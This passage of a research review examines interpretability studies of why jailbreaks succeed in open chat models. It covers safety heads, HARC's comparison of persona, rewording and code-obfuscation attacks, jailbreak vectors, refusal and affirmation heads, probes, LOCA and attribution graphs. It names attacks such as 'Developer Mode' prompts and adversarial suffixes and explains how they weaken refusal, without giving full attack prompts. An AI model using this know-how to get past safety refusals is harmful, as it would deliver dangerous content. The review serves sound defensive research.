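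The team also stopped each reply after 32 tokens, so the figures describe only how replies begin and could miss a late refusal like Haiku's.

Deng and colleagues then used a version of the reply inversion task to test what the safety heads do. In Llama, switching off safety heads cut the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0 to 51.5 percent, and amplifying them raised it to 96.2 percent. These heads seem to help the model recognise harm. In Qwen, switching them off changed nothing, while amplifying them fivefold lowered the share from 97.1 to 44.6 percent. The team attributes this drop to Qwen's safety heads promoting refusal, which is the wrong response to a harmful request in this task.

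So "safety heads" have at least two different functions, and continuation outcompeting refusal is not always separate from a failure to recognise harm. If the outcompeted heads are the ones that recognise harm, as in Llama, the model may continue partly because it detects the harm less well. The study covered only two models and one type of attack, too few to know which function is more common.

### Three attack types compared

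Most of these studies examine one kind of attack, each with its own measurements, which makes it hard to tell whether the attacks differ or only the methods. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, put three attack types through the same analysis in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the assistant-start tokens, as Zhao's team had done, and then looked for matching signals during the reply. In a late layer of Llama, successful attacks differed like this:

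| Attack type | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Semantic rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in this layer. They are closely aligned in the middle of the model, where it would have been hard to tell them apart with the same measurements.

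Persona framing fits the roleplay results, since the model represents the request as harmful but its refusal signal is weak. Semantic rewriting, in which an attacker rewords the request until the model accepts it, is harder to explain. The model answered despite a strong projection onto the refusal direction, so a strong projection can't be enough to produce a refusal. The low harmfulness signal may be partly accurate, because a reworded request can sound less harmful. Code obfuscation, which disguises the request as a programming task, is the clearest case of a jailbreak hiding the harm.

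For persona framing and semantic rewriting, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, but too late to change course. Some recovery is expected because the model's input by then includes the harmful text it has written, much as Haiku could read "BOMB" only after spelling it. The team also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find. They describe the recovery for code obfuscation inconsistently, calling it weak but distinct from harmless replies in one place and grouping it with them elsewhere.

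The team then fine-tuned the models so that harmful inputs would activate both directions together, before and during the reply. This method, called HARC, cut the success rate of semantic rewriting in Llama from 47 to 6 percent, but that of code obfuscation fell only from 35 to 29 percent. They argue that the training can only strengthen an existing harm signal, and that code obfuscation leaves little of one.

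The comparison with ordinary refusal training complicates this argument. Fine-tuning on the same data without linking the directions cut the success rate of semantic rewriting to 4.7 percent, so the link isn't needed to stop that attack. The link's advantage was fewer wrongful refusals. On one test, the HARC model refused 3.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 23.9 percent after ordinary training. When the team combined HARC with training on preferred and rejected replies, code obfuscation succeeded only 6 percent of the time in Llama. Either that model had simply learned to refuse odd-looking code, or it could detect the harm in some form that the measured harmfulness direction largely missed.

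## Is there one mechanism, and how well do the explanations hold up?

Persona framing, rewording and disguised code had different effects inside the models that Chua's team studied, which suggests that jailbreaks have no single explanation. But other researchers have found that a correction derived from one kind of jailbreak also stops very different ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of the model's processing.

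### Evidence for a shared mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference it made to the model's activity at the end of the prompt:

jailbreak vector = mean of (activity with the jailbreak − activity without it)

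If two jailbreaks work in the same way, their vectors should be similar, and subtracting one jailbreak's vector should also stop the other. The vectors were similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The team then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activity on jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Whichever type the vector came from, no more than 14 percent still succeeded on average, compared with 57 to 71 percent when the team subtracted a random vector of the same length. Even the vector from adversarial suffixes stopped every example tested in three models.

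This is good evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common, but that may just be the difference between refusing and answering, which would explain little. Each vector runs from requests that the model tends to refuse to versions that it tends to answer, and the team measured it at the end of the prompt, where the decision to refuse is already visible. A weaker harmfulness signal would be a more specific explanation, but it fits the results only partly. The jailbreaks that lowered this signal most were not the most successful, and one persona attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests in Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small drop in the signal.

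In *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which became *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), a team at Zhejiang University looked for common changes in particular components. They tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They searched for attention heads that push the model towards refusal, with a word like "Sorry", or towards affirmation, with a word like "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one refusal head and one affirmation head stood out. The table gives the refusal head's activity as a share of its average on harmful requests, and the affirmation head's activity as a share of its average on harmless requests.

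| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The team concludes that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components, but their figures show exceptions to both. The suffix and PAIR attacks left the refusal head fully active, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly activated the affirmation head. In every case the balance between the two shifts away from refusal, but that is nearly the same as observing that the model answered.

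He and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The more a jailbreak shifted the balance between the heads, the more likely a probe was to classify it as harmless, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some of this correlation results from the method, because the team used the probes to choose the words they then used to identify the heads. They also note that an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

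### Evidence for different mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes on the activity of five open models at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. When the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts, accuracy was above 80 percent in three models and at least 70 percent in the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

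The team then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was mostly below 70 percent and often below chance. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, although they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes missed.

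Part of this result may simply reflect how widely success rates varied between attack methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 4 percent and the highest was 40 percent. A probe could score well by recognising the method and how often it works, without detecting why it works. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method.

The team therefore also used the probes to change the models' activity. Changes guided by a small non-linear probe, which can respond to combinations of features, affected compliance more than changes guided by a linear one. They take this as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. But the non-linear probe's procedure adjusted each token's activity separately over many steps, while the linear probe's procedure added the same vector everywhere, and this difference may explain some of the advantage. A second kind of non-linear probe, used with the same procedure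 as the first, did less well.

One correction could stop all the attacks even if they have different causes. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 5, and that signal equals the harm signal times the strength of the link between harm and refusal. A plain harmful request has a harm signal of 10 and a link strength of 0.8, so the refusal signal is 8. An attack that hides the harm lowers the harm signal to 4, which reduces the refusal signal to 3.2. An attack that weakens the link to 0.3 reduces the refusal signal to 3. Adding 3 to the refusal signal restores refusal in both cases, raising it to 6.2 and 6. But a probe trained to predict jailbreak success from a low harm signal would miss the second attack, because the harm signal is still 10.

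Subtracting a jailbreak vector may restore refusal whatever caused the model to comply, whereas a probe tested on an unfamiliar attack looks for a particular cause, such as a low harm signal. Both sets of results can therefore be correct if jailbreaks have different causes earlier on but a common late effect on refusal.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If causes vary between attacks, they may also vary between requests. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore explain individual jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for a small set of changes to the model's activity that makes it refuse the jailbreak too:

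1. Match the tokens. The jailbreak is usually longer, so LOCA repeats tokens of the original request until the lengths agree. The template tokens after the request are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
2. Measure the gap between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each prompt. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
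3. Estimate the effect of each possible change. A change sets the strength of one feature at one token of the jailbreak to its strength at the matching token of the original. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activity into more readable parts.
4. Make the change that should reduce the gap most, then recalculate and repeat, since each change can alter the effect of the next.

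The estimate in step 3 is a slope multiplied by a distance:

estimated change in gap = slope × (strength in original − strength in jailbreak)

Suppose the slope is −2, so the gap shrinks by 2 for each unit of the feature. If the feature's strength is 2 in the original and 0.5 in the jailbreak, the estimate is −2 × 1.5 = −3.

In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed six to eight changes on average to produce the first token of a refusal. It needed about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods, including the one from Yeo and colleagues, generally failed even after 20 changes. Both were built for other purposes, so the comparison somewhat favors LOCA. But the reasons for its advantage are fairly clear. The older methods average a feature's influence over all tokens and choose every change at once, and LOCA did worse in Gemma 2 when Kumar and Ahuja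 made it do the same.

The first token is an imperfect sign of refusal. One jailbreak asks for several numbered pieces of writing, so the reply opens with the Roman numeral "I", and many refusals also begin with "I". In Llama, about 10 percent of successful jailbreaks had the same first word as the refusal. LOCA still outperformed the other methods in a check of full replies to 50 prompts.

It is less certain whether the changes explain the jailbreak. In one example, the prompt told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring illegal firearms. In a middle layer, LOCA restored the refusal with two changes, strengthening a feature for harmful requests and weakening a feature for requests to write code. A plausible explanation is that the jailbreak hides the harm and makes the request resemble programming. In an earlier layer, LOCA needed five changes, and the last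 one strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja concede that they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

Matching the request tokens at random also worked about as well as the other matching schemes. The researchers suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry similar safety information. If so, some of the changes may add a general sign of a refused request without reversing the jailbreak's specific effects. Even if a small set of changes is enough to restore refusal, the jailbreak may have worked by disturbing other parts of the model.

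Still, the location of the changes is consistent with varied causes and a common late effect. LOCA mostly selected tokens within the user's request in Llama's early layers, but by the middle layers it mostly selected template tokens and punctuation.

### Comparing attribution graphs across prompts

Attribution graphs also explain one prompt at a time, and people have to interpret them by hand. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to compare many graphs automatically. They built graphs of Llama 2 7B for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a benign request and an attempted jailbreak, and calculated four measures of how the graph differed between the two prompts. Four of the 30 jailbreak attempts succeeded.

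Only a measure called path rerouting correlated significantly with jailbreak success. A path is a chain of linked features, and its strength is the product of the weights of its links. For example, a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on the benign prompt has a strength of 0.2. If the second weight falls to 0.1 under attack, the strength falls to 0.05, a change of 75 percent. Path rerouting is the average relative change in strength over the benign prompt's 20 strongest paths. Its correlation with success was 0.461 (p = 0.010). "Safety suppression", the number of features that weakened, had a correlation of −0.127 (p = 0.503). Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features instead of suppressing them.

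The benign comparison prompts can't support that conclusion. A question about cooking is unlikely to activate features for harm or refusal, so the attack has little to suppress. The count also includes every feature that weakened, whether or not it relates to safety. A better comparison would be the same harmful request without the attack.

The prompts in a pair also differ in topic. All four successful attacks moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one, for example from cooking through chemistry to explosives, so path rerouting may partly measure the change of subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because seven failed attacks had a similar structure and all scored lower than the four successes. But the team noticed this separation after seeing the results, and it rests on only 11 prompts.

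The correlation still rests on the original 30 pairs. An appendix describes another 500, with 42 successful attacks, but these combined unrelated topics, and their graphs had so little in common that path rerouting was exactly zero in every case. Wagle and colleagues correctly treat this as a limit of the measure.

The correlation also depends on which layers the graphs cover. The main analysis uses the first six of the model's 32 layers, and when the team extended it to 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). They attribute the drop to layers where the extracted features reproduce the model's activity poorly. But two of the original six layers have the same problem, with the features accounting for only 21 and 44 percent of the variation. The graphs also have no links between tokens, so they could not show a failure of attention like the one proposed for Haiku.

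Finally, the team switched off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each successful attack. Refusal did not return in any of the four cases. The team attributes this to attacks acting through many features at once. They may be right, but the three features made up only about 15 percent of the newly emerged activity, and the team chose them for their strength rather than their effect on the reply. LOCA's results show that, in other models, a handful of changes can restore refusal when researchers choose them by their estimated effect.

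### What makes an explanation credible

A good explanation should predict what happens on prompts that weren't used to find it. Leaving out a whole attack method, as Kirch and colleagues did, is a harder test than leaving out random prompts, because versions of one attack share much of their wording. LOCA fits its changes to each prompt, so it needs a different test. If resemblance to programming helped the "Developer Mode" prompt succeed, a version that sounds less like programming should fail more often. Anthropic's researchers tested a similar prediction by replacing "make" with "detect" in the separated-letters prompt.

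To isolate the effect of an attack, a study needs to compare the jailbreak with the same harmful request on its own and with a harmless request in the same wrapper. If the study intervenes on the model, it also needs to test a random change of equal size, because disturbing a model can by itself stop a jailbreak. In one test in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a random vector cut an attack's success rate to 30 percent in Qwen, but partly by making the model produce broken-off replies, which should not be counted as restored refusals.

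An intervention should also leave answers to benign requests unchanged. One intervention in the roleplay study failed this test badly in Gemma. Kirch and colleagues checked that their interventions preserved scores on a test of general knowledge, but that doesn't measure unnecessary refusals. A natural test for LOCA would be to make the same changes while the model reads a harmless request in the same jailbreak wrapper. If the model refuses this request too, the changes have probably triggered a general refusal without restoring its ability to recognise the harm.

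The explanations also need testing on larger and newer models. The largest model in these five studies has 27 billion parameters, and all the models are open ones well behind the leading commercial models of 2026. Even a modest increase in size can change the results. The nested-fiction attack left the refusal head at 10 percent of its usual level in Llama 2 7B, but at 70 percent in the 13B version. Real attacks can also take several messages, and He and colleagues suggest repeating their measurements at each turn to find when the model stops refusing.
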